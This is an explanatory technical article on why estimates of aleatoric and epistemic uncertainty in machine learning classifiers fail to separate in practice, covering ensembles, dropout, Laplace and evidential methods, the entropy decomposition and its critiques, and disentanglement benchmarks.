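# Why estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fail to separate in practice

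## The two kinds of uncertainty and how models estimate them

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far to trust a machine learning model's predictions. Much of it concerns classifiers, which take an input such as a photo and output a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. If a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, its prediction is uncertain, but the probabilities don't show why. Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and it usually shrinks as the training data grow. *Total uncertainty* is all the uncertainty about a prediction, whatever its source.

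Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, whereas no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

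*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Suppose an image classifier receives two photos that it cannot label reliably. One clearly shows an unfamiliar kind of object, and in the other, something hides the object. The first photo should produce high epistemic uncertainty, and the sensible response is to ask a human, who may well recognise the object. The second should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and the sensible response is to take a new picture, because a human can't see the object either.

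Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only in a narrow sense, since more training data would not reveal the hidden object but a different picture would. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one measurement and separate when a second is added. The second measurement lowers aleatoric uncertainty and tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, since the model has more to learn. So the two kinds are well defined only once the inputs, the classes and the family of models are fixed. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that existing discussions are incoherent, because researchers care about more distinct quantities than two words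 can cover. The convention is good enough for the two photos, because the remedies differ once the photo and the list of classes are fixed.

Epistemic uncertainty also has more than one source. Limited data leave open which model in the chosen family is best, and the family may contain no good model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the second problem is very hard to measure and that most analyses assume the family does contain a good model. Flexible models such as large neural networks make that assumption easier to defend, but they need more data to identify the best one.

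### Why the distinction matters for decisions

The source of a system's uncertainty may not matter if the system has to answer immediately, but it starts to matter when the system can refuse, wait or gather information instead.

In the photo example, referring a photo to a human involves two decisions. The first is whether to abstain, which means declining to answer on the inputs where the model is most uncertain. A total uncertainty score may be enough for this, since both photos are likely to lead to errors. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) follow recent practice and use total uncertainty for abstention in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. The second decision is where to send the rejected photo, and this is when the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is used.

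Another use is active learning, in which developers choose which unlabelled examples to pay annotators to label. If developers rank examples by total uncertainty, they could select many photos with hidden objects, whose labels would teach the model little. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty should favour photos of unfamiliar objects.

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of picking out inputs unlike the training data, such as a photo of an unfamiliar object. Researchers often use it as a stand-in test of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that a model should lack knowledge about things absent from its training data. The detector must also avoid flagging familiar but ambiguous photos, which it cannot distinguish from unfamiliar ones using only a total uncertainty score.

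### Second-order distributions

A single set of class probabilities cannot show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is one half. If nothing is known about its bias, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, averaging over those values also gives one half.

The usual remedy is a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over possible class probabilities, which represents the model's uncertainty about its own probabilities. For a problem with $K$ classes, a candidate prediction is a list $\theta = (\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The second-order distribution $Q$ gives a weight to each such list. For the photo with the hidden object, $Q$ should concentrate around a list such as (0.5, 0.5), because the two classes are equally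 likely and uncertainty about those probabilities is low. For the unfamiliar object, $Q$ should spread over very different lists.

In principle, Bayesian statistics gives $Q$ directly. One starts with a distribution over the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), updates it on the training data, and passes the photo through the network with every plausible setting of the weights, each of which gives one list of probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for a network of realistic size, so practical methods approximate it or estimate $Q$ another way.

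*Deep ensembles* are the most direct approach. Engineers train several networks separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights, and use the disagreement between them to estimate epistemic uncertainty. With five networks, $Q$ is five lists of probabilities with equal weight. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, and report the explanation that separately trained networks end up at quite different solutions that fit the data about equally well. These solutions can make different predictions for an unfamiliar object. The drawback is that five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one. Five is also a very small sample of all the plausible networks.

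*Monte Carlo dropout* gets its variety from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off for predictions, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same photo through many times (de Jong and colleagues use 50 passes). Each pass gives a slightly different list. The method requires no extra training, but the variants all stay close to a single solution, so according to Gillis and Trappenberg it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The size of the estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer picks.

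The *Laplace approximation* starts from a trained network. It measures how steeply the training error rises as the weights move away from their final values, and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to match. The distribution is wide where the error barely changes, because the data do little to constrain the weights there. Sampling weights from this distribution gives the lists of probabilities. To keep the computation manageable, most versions treat only the last layer this way, so they ignore any uncertainty in the features that earlier layers extract from the photo. That seems like a real gap for unfamiliar objects, because if the earlier layers turn a strange object into the features of a familiar one, varying the last layer won't reveal the problem.

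*Evidential networks* use a single pass, without sampling, to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. For two classes, it has two positive parameters. With parameters (1, 1) it is flat, so every list is equally plausible, while with (50, 50) it concentrates near (0.5, 0.5). Both have the same average, but their parameters sum to 2 and 100, and the method treats this sum as the amount of evidence. Its weakness is that the network has to learn how much evidence to output. Gillis and Trappenberg write that the basic version is often overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Prior networks, one variant, address this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which works only to the extent that those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Posterior networks, another variant, add a model of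 how densely the training data cover each region.

### Methods that give a single score

Some methods produce no second-order distribution. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh) groups these as deterministic methods because each one outputs a score for the input directly. The Mahalanobis method, for example, takes the features that a trained network computes for the training photos, fits a Gaussian cluster to them for each class, and scores a new photo by the distance of its features from the clusters. The distance accounts for each cluster's shape, so the same difference counts for more in a direction where the training photos' features hardly vary.

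A clear photo of an unfamiliar object should land far from every cluster and score high. The score for the photo with the hidden object is harder to predict. If the training set contained many similar obstructed photos, the photo may land close to them and score low, even though no one could label it. That is acceptable for a score meant only to track unfamiliarity, but the score can't be divided into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so an aleatoric estimate has to come from elsewhere. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a related method, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the density of training data around the photo's features and aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of the network's ordinary class probabilities.

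### The entropy decomposition

A second-order distribution still has to become two numbers before anyone can set a threshold on it. The standard way to do this relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its outcomes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For two classes, it runs from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely.

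The *entropy decomposition* splits total entropy into average entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). For an ensemble of $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \ldots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, it reads:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total term is the entropy of the members' average prediction, while the aleatoric term is the average of the members' individual entropies. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning for the aleatoric term. If one knew which set of probabilities was correct, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, and the entropy of that set would be purely aleatoric. Since nobody knows which set is correct, the formula averages the entropy over the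 candidates.

The remainder, the epistemic term $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much learning which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is never negative and is zero exactly when all members agree.

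Two members and two classes are enough to see the formula at work.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The first row shows the ideal result for the hidden object. Both members give even odds, so each has an entropy of 1 bit and there is no disagreement. The second row shows an extreme version of the unfamiliar object. Each member assigns probability 1 to a different class, so the average entropy is 0. The total is 1 bit in both rows because it depends only on the average prediction. A system that used only the total could not determine whether to call a human or take another picture.

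Most real predictions look more like the third row, where one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The average prediction (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The members' own entropies are 0.47 and 1, which average to 0.73. This average counts as aleatoric and the remaining 0.15 as epistemic, so the formula attributes most of the uncertainty to the data.

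When the target is a number instead of a class, the same idea works with variance. Each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

### Where the split came from

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Engineers and risk analysts later used the terms for two components of a model's total uncertainty.

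The epistemic term of the formula was first used in machine learning to choose which data to label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for the input whose label would give the most information about a model's parameters. Computing this directly takes a lot of computation, because the model must be updated for every candidate input and every possible label. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could rewrite the problem in terms of the predicted labels, which requires only the entropies above. The resulting score, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), favours inputs on which the model is uncertain overall but each individual setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, as in the second row of the table.

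In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the two terms into deep learning for images. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty by having a network predict its own noise level, and epistemic uncertainty by using Monte Carlo dropout. They argued that modelling aleatoric uncertainty is usually more useful because large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, but that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

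*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) presents the full decomposition, with its two terms as estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The paper tests it on small synthetic problems. In one, 750 data points were dense in some regions and sparse in others, and the noise level varied independently of the density. The epistemic estimate rose where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. On two of three problems, choosing new training points by the epistemic estimate produced clearly better models than choosing them by total uncertainty. On the third, where the two scores behaved alike, the models were about equally good. These results were encouraging, but the problems were tiny and the model could represent their kind of noise well.

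On larger problems, the two estimates have proved hard to separate. Much of the evidence uses rank correlation (Spearman's rho), which measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same inputs, on a scale from -1 to 1. If a set of photos is ranked once by the aleatoric estimate and once by the epistemic estimate, the correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other.

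## Where the entropy formula goes wrong

The entropy formula itself is part of the problem. Wimmer and colleagues tested it without training a network, by writing down a second-order distribution and checking whether the formula gave sensible values. They concluded that the formula's two parts do not measure what their names suggest.

### Ignorance and conflict

With two classes, yes and no, a second-order distribution is a belief about one number, the probability of yes. Wimmer and colleagues ask that measures of uncertainty meet six requirements:

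- No measure is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief puts all its weight on one probability.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every probability is equally plausible.
- Spreading a belief out around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty (or, in a weaker version, does not lower them).
- Moving a belief towards even odds, without changing its spread, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty (again with a weaker version).
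- Moving a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

In a flat belief, every probability of yes from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians often use it to represent total ignorance, so its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible. But the entropy formula gives it only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric, because most probabilities between 0 and 1 leave the answer far from certain. The formula gives the maximum epistemic uncertainty, 1 bit, to a belief split evenly between "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Someone with that belief arguably knows more than someone with the flat one, because they have ruled out every probability in between.

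The formula also fails the requirement that moving a belief without changing its width should leave its epistemic score unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues report a score of 0.04 for a belief spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 for one spread evenly over 0.45 to 0.85. The 0.08 appears to be a slip, since the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043. Those scores still differ, and the difference grows as the belief moves towards 0 or 1. A belief of the same width that covers 0.6 to 1 scores 0.068.

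Total uncertainty fails differently, because it depends only on the average prediction. Spreading a belief out around the same average does not raise it, so it is 1 bit for both the flat belief and the even bet. Epistemic uncertainty seems to meet the weak version of the spreading requirement, although Wimmer and colleagues say it does not. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that spreading a belief around the same average can never lower mutual information. The counterexample from Wimmer and colleagues compares two beliefs with different averages.

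Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. It is the average divergence of the candidates from their mean prediction, so it is largest when they completely contradict each other. The flat belief includes many candidates close to the mean, which lower the average.

The aleatoric part has a related weakness. Under the flat belief, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is just the average over the possibilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe average entropy as an estimator of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and warn that this estimate can be highly inaccurate. A photo of an unfamiliar object could therefore get a high aleatoric score because the model knows little about it, and the system would ask for a new picture when it should call a human.

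### Why the parts may not add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether any good measures of the two kinds of uncertainty could add up to the total. Suppose a learner has to predict the toss of a coin that is in fact fair, and has not yet seen it tossed. Because the learner knows nothing about the coin, an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, and so should total uncertainty. If both maxima are 1 bit, the aleatoric part has to be 0 for the parts to add up to the total, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit.

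As the tosses accumulate, epistemic uncertainty should shrink to zero and total uncertainty should approach the true aleatoric value. Total minus epistemic uncertainty approaches the same value from below. On this view, this difference is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, and the bound is loosest when data are scarce. One solution is to let the two parts sum to more than the total, and another is to measure them on different scales.

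The entropy formula avoids this contradiction only because it gives the flat belief so little epistemic uncertainty. The argument therefore depends on requiring a flat belief to score highest. Sale, Hofman and colleagues acknowledge in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that this requirement is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

### The case for the formula

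Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, reject the requirement. They imagine a machine with a button that lights up either red or green. Someone is sure that it always shows the same colour, but doesn't know which. They argue that this case, the even bet, should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, since one press would remove all doubt about every later press. In their view, epistemic uncertainty should depend on how much the possible predictions differ, not on how many there are.

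The flat belief also looks more reasonable from this angle. Learning the exact probability of yes would leave an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label, a reduction of 0.28 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues derive entropy from a similar starting point. Suppose a forecaster is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The lowest loss they can expect, given what they believe, is the entropy of their belief about the label.

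This defence seems right about what the formula measures, and Wimmer and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics. But the aleatoric term is still not a property of the photo. The 0.72 bits are the uncertainty the learner expects to remain, given a belief that may be badly wrong. The formula works as it stands for estimating how much a prediction might improve, but it can show whether the photo is ambiguous only if the learner's belief is accurate.

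### What happens with trained networks

Wimmer and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos), which have ten classes each. They trained deep ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations with ten samples on between 1% and 100% of the available data. Because the formula makes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total, they expected its aleatoric estimate to start too low and rise towards the true value as the amount of data grew.

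The table gives average scores on the test images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data and method | Aleatoric, 1% of data | Aleatoric, 10% | Aleatoric, 100% | Epistemic, 1% of data | Epistemic, 10% | Epistemic, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.710 | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.152 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 0.636 | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, ensemble | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
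| MNIST, Laplace | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.531 | 0.072 |

In three of the four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell steeply as the amount of data grew. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's estimate was about 15 times as high with 1% of the data as with all of it, although the photos were no more ambiguous. A likely reason is that each poorly trained network gives uncertain predictions, and the formula counts all of that uncertainty as aleatoric. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, where almost all of the estimated uncertainty was epistemic when there was little data, much as the authors had hoped.

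They also shrank the images. At 10% resolution, an image is 3 by 3 pixels. The MNIST ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose from 0.005 at full resolution to 0.529, but its epistemic estimate reached only 0.012. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.114, and the Laplace approximation's was below 0.01. The Laplace approximation on MNIST again differed, with an epistemic estimate of 0.313.

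Wimmer and colleagues count the low epistemic scores as a fault because they expected the model to have more left to learn when the images were harder. These scores are weaker evidence than the experiment on data size, because a network trained on thousands of 3-by-3 images may have learned nearly everything it can from them. Low epistemic uncertainty would then be correct.

Another experiment suggests that the formula is only part of the problem. Networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given random polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, as it should for unfamiliar shapes, while with the ensemble both estimates rose. On rectangles that were nearly square, and so inherently ambiguous, the ensemble behaved roughly as expected, but the Laplace approximation classed most of the uncertainty as epistemic. The formula was the same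 each time, so the difference must come from the second-order distributions.

### What a small ensemble cannot express

Even a well-behaved formula has to be computed from a handful of predictions. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that having so few predictions restricts which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values can occur.

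In an ensemble with five members and two classes, aleatoric uncertainty is zero only if every member is certain. Five certain members can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic uncertainty can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. For a value between 0 and 0.72 bits, at least one member has to be less than certain, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose four members give yes a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The fifth member's entropy is 0.469 bits, so the average entropy, which is the aleatoric part, is 0.094 bits. The mean prediction is 0.98, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits. The epistemic part is the remaining 0.048 bits, about half the aleatoric part, even though four of the five members' predictions have zero entropy.

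No other set of five predictions with the same total can have a larger epistemic part. With five members and two classes, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever the total is below about 0.38 bits. With fifty members, 49 could be certain of yes and one certain of no. The mean would still be 0.98, but all 0.141 bits would be epistemic.

For an ensemble of $N$ members, the impossible pairs all have an aleatoric uncertainty below $1/N$ bits, which is 0.2 bits for five members. Christensen and colleagues prove this for two classes. For more classes, they conjecture which curves separate the possible pairs from the impossible ones, and prove that these curves stay within the same limit. Their simulations and trained networks agree with the conjecture.

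Small ensembles also underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average. If each of five members is independently certain of yes or certain of no, with equal chance, the true epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, but the formula gives 0.83 bits on average because the members sometimes agree by luck. Christensen and colleagues correct for this bias when they compare ensembles of different sizes. Adding members reduces both problems.

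### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

The limit matters most for confident networks, and larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. They present the limit as a partial cause of this decline.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls the decline "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and proposes another cause. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups got larger, their averages disagreed less, and that disagreement became worse at picking out images from a different dataset. This happens because averages over larger groups all approach the same prediction, so comparing them leaves out any disagreement among the networks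 within a group.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally by averaging over many units, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch acknowledges that these results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it. On MNIST, the wider ensembles were still slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, because a score can shrink everywhere and still rank the images well. But the collapse makes the epistemic score hard to compare with a fixed threshold or with the aleatoric score.

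Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues, more radically, that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the model's lack of knowledge. In one experiment, a hidden coin toss sets the probability of yes at a test point to either 0.1 or 0.9, and the data contain no information about the toss. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats (0.53 bits). Eight small networks disagreed by 0.231 nats early in training but by only 0.00035 nats at the end, because they had all learned to predict 0.5, the best single prediction. For their disagreement to match the true uncertainty, half would have had to predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

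Young's proof of this collapse covers networks that learn the best average prediction across many such problems, but not an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset. For a case closer to that, Young analyses linear models with more weights than data points. Doubling the scale of these models' random starting weights quadruples the variance between ensemble members, even though the data are the same. Practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, so the theorems are a reason for caution about them more than a description of how they behave.

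### Alternative measures

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the entropy formula. All of them start from the same second-order distribution, so none can recover disagreement that the networks have lost. If every network makes the same prediction, each replacement gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

Schweighofer and colleagues object that mutual information compares each member with the average prediction, as if the average were the truth. They instead compare every member with every other and average the Kullback-Leibler divergences. They leave the aleatoric part unchanged. Sale and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance of each class's probability across the members, summed over the classes. The table applies both measures to the beliefs from earlier.

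| Belief about the probability of yes | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Label-wise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Even bet between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Even spread, 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| Even spread, 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.027 |

Pairwise divergence gives the flat belief much more epistemic uncertainty, and it can separate some beliefs that the entropy formula scores identically. But it still changes when a belief moves, and a single confident prediction that disagrees with the rest can make it enormous. Schweighofer and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, measuring how often an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one, where guessing would give 0.5. With Monte Carlo dropout, pairwise divergence raised this from 0.682 to 0.720. With an ensemble of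 ten different networks, it made almost no difference (0.717 against 0.718).

Label-wise variance fixes the problem with moving beliefs, as the last two rows show. It also guarantees that aleatoric uncertainty rises when a belief moves towards even odds, which entropy does not. But it still scores the even bet above the flat belief, so the objection to mutual information as a measure of conflict applies to it too. In practice the two measures are hard to tell apart. When Sale and colleagues used them to separate CIFAR-10 photos from images of house numbers, variance scored 0.761 and mutual information scored 0.760.

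*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) proposes a family of uncertainty measures. A proper scoring rule penalises probability forecasts so that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Total uncertainty is the learner's expected penalty for its average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is its expected penalty for predicting the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. This explains why the parts add up, though the aleatoric part is still an estimate based on the learner's distribution over the true probabilities. With log loss as the penalty, the result is the entropy formula.

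The choice of penalty can then depend on the task. If a system only has to name the most likely class, the penalty can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero whenever all members give the highest probability to the same class, even if one gives it 0.9 and another 0.6. In the 2025 experiments of Hofman and colleagues, this measure was consistently the best for active learning, though it would be a poor general measure of epistemic uncertainty. For abstention, the best penalty was generally the one used to judge the predictions. For out-of-distribution detection, it was the log loss, whose epistemic part is mutual information.

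## Testing whether two uncertainty estimates are separate

All of these formulas return two numbers, and the next step is to check that the numbers measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues call a pair of estimates *disentangled* if it meets four conditions:

- The aleatoric estimate has a high rank correlation with the true aleatoric uncertainty.
- The epistemic estimate has a high rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty.
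- The aleatoric estimate has a low rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty.
- The epistemic estimate has a low rank correlation with the true aleatoric uncertainty.

The first two conditions require the estimates to be accurate, and the last two require them to be separate. Random numbers would meet the last two conditions. De Jong and colleagues show that reporting total uncertainty as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate could meet the first two.

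Researchers can't check these conditions directly because they can't observe the true uncertainties of a real photo. Instead, they have compared the estimates with each other, changed one kind of uncertainty at a time, and built artificial data where both kinds are known.

### Correlation between the estimates

Comparing the two estimates with each other does not require true values. If both rank a set of photos almost identically, they are very unlikely to measure two different properties.

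Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods, 12 of which produce a second-order distribution that the entropy formula can split. They trained a pretrained network for 50 more passes through the data for ImageNet, and trained networks from scratch for CIFAR-10. They ran each method five times.

On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for every method except the shallow ensemble, a version of a deep ensemble that uses less compute because its output layers share the rest of the network. Adding corrupted photos, which should raise epistemic uncertainty more than aleatoric, lowered the ImageNet correlations only slightly.

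The Bregman decomposition, which splits a model's expected loss into aleatoric, epistemic and bias terms, gave similar correlations. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because only the epistemic estimate was new. The aleatoric term depends on the true label probabilities, which are unknown, so the authors estimated it by average entropy, as the entropy formula does.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates may be unavoidable. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous photos than clear ones, so a model's epistemic uncertainty may also be higher on the ambiguous ones. To measure this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues used a version of ImageNet that several people had labelled. They took the entropy of the human labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and correlated it with each method's Bregman epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45, which they treat as the unavoidable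 part. On CIFAR-10, the highest correlation was 0.39, for a method whose own aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a correlation above 0.99.

They also found a pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15. The epistemic score was the Mahalanobis distance from the training photos, and the aleatoric score was the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. This shows that scores on ImageNet are not always strongly correlated, but it doesn't show that this pair is disentangled. The Mahalanobis method was trained on the same kind of corrupted photos that the benchmark used to test epistemic uncertainty, and it no longer performed best when the corruption was stronger. Also, if the true uncertainties have a correlation near 0.45, two accurate estimates should too, so a correlation of 0.15 would suggest that at least one of the scores is inaccurate.

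### Whether the correlation is a fault

De Jong and colleagues reject this test. Suppose each estimate equals its own true uncertainty times a constant, plus some error. If ambiguous photos also tend to be unfamiliar, the two estimates will correlate, even though neither responds to the wrong kind of uncertainty. Two copies of total uncertainty would also correlate, so a high correlation can't show whether the estimates are separate. De Jong and colleagues conclude that a high correlation on a dataset like ImageNet is a sign of a well-calibrated model.

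The argument is right that some correlation is expected, but its conclusion goes too far because the size of the correlation also matters. In the argument's own model, if the errors are independent, the estimates cannot correlate more strongly than the true uncertainties do, because random error only pulls the correlation towards zero. The 0.45 figure is therefore enough, in principle, to answer the objection, since 0.78 is too high if 0.45 is correct.

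However, 0.45 is a rough figure, and the real correlation could be higher because noise in the labels lowers it. Annotators agree completely on many photos, which produces many ties, and Mucsányi and colleagues accept that the exact amount of disagreement on the others is quite noisy. When they picked each method's best score for predicting human disagreement, almost all reached only 0.37 to 0.46. An epistemic estimate with a correlation of 0.45 therefore predicts disagreement about as well as the scores picked for that purpose, and may be close to the highest value these labels allow.

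Two other problems have the opposite effect. The comparison uses a model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and any aleatoric uncertainty included in that estimate raises the correlation. People may also disagree about a photo because its identifying features are hard to spot, which de Jong and colleagues would count as epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody knows how these errors balance out. Correlations near 0.99 are still very hard to defend, because the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties would have to rank the photos almost identically. The case against a method with a correlation of 0.78 is weaker.

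### Changing one uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on how the uncertainties correlate in a dataset. It consists of two experiments:

- **Dataset size.** They train a model on between 1% and 100% of the data. As the data grow, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.
- **Label noise.** They shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels. As the noise grows, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly the same.

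In each experiment, they use the model's error rate on test data as a stand-in for the uncertainty they are changing. They average each estimate over the test set and compute its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the error rate across the training runs. This gives four correlations, which they combine into the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|r_{a,\text{noise}} - 1| + |r_{e,\text{size}} - 1| + |r_{a,\text{size}}| + |r_{e,\text{noise}}|\Big)$$

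Here $r_{a,\text{noise}}$ is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the error rate in the label-noise experiment, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The score is 0 for a perfect pair of estimates and 0.5 for two identical estimates that correlate perfectly with the error rate in both experiments.

They tested four methods on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. With the entropy formula, the methods' average errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.46. When the network instead predicted a variance for each class score, the errors were higher, from 0.51 to 0.73, mainly because label noise raised both uncertainty estimates.

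For ImageNet, they trained a deep ensemble from scratch. The table shows the four terms of the error for this ensemble and for two ensembles on CIFAR-10, all computed with the entropy formula. The ideal value in every row is zero.

| Requirement | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate follows label noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
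| Epistemic estimate follows dataset size | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| Aleatoric estimate does not follow dataset size | 0.947 | 0.902 | above 0.9 |
| Epistemic estimate does not follow label noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | above 0.9 |
| UDE | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

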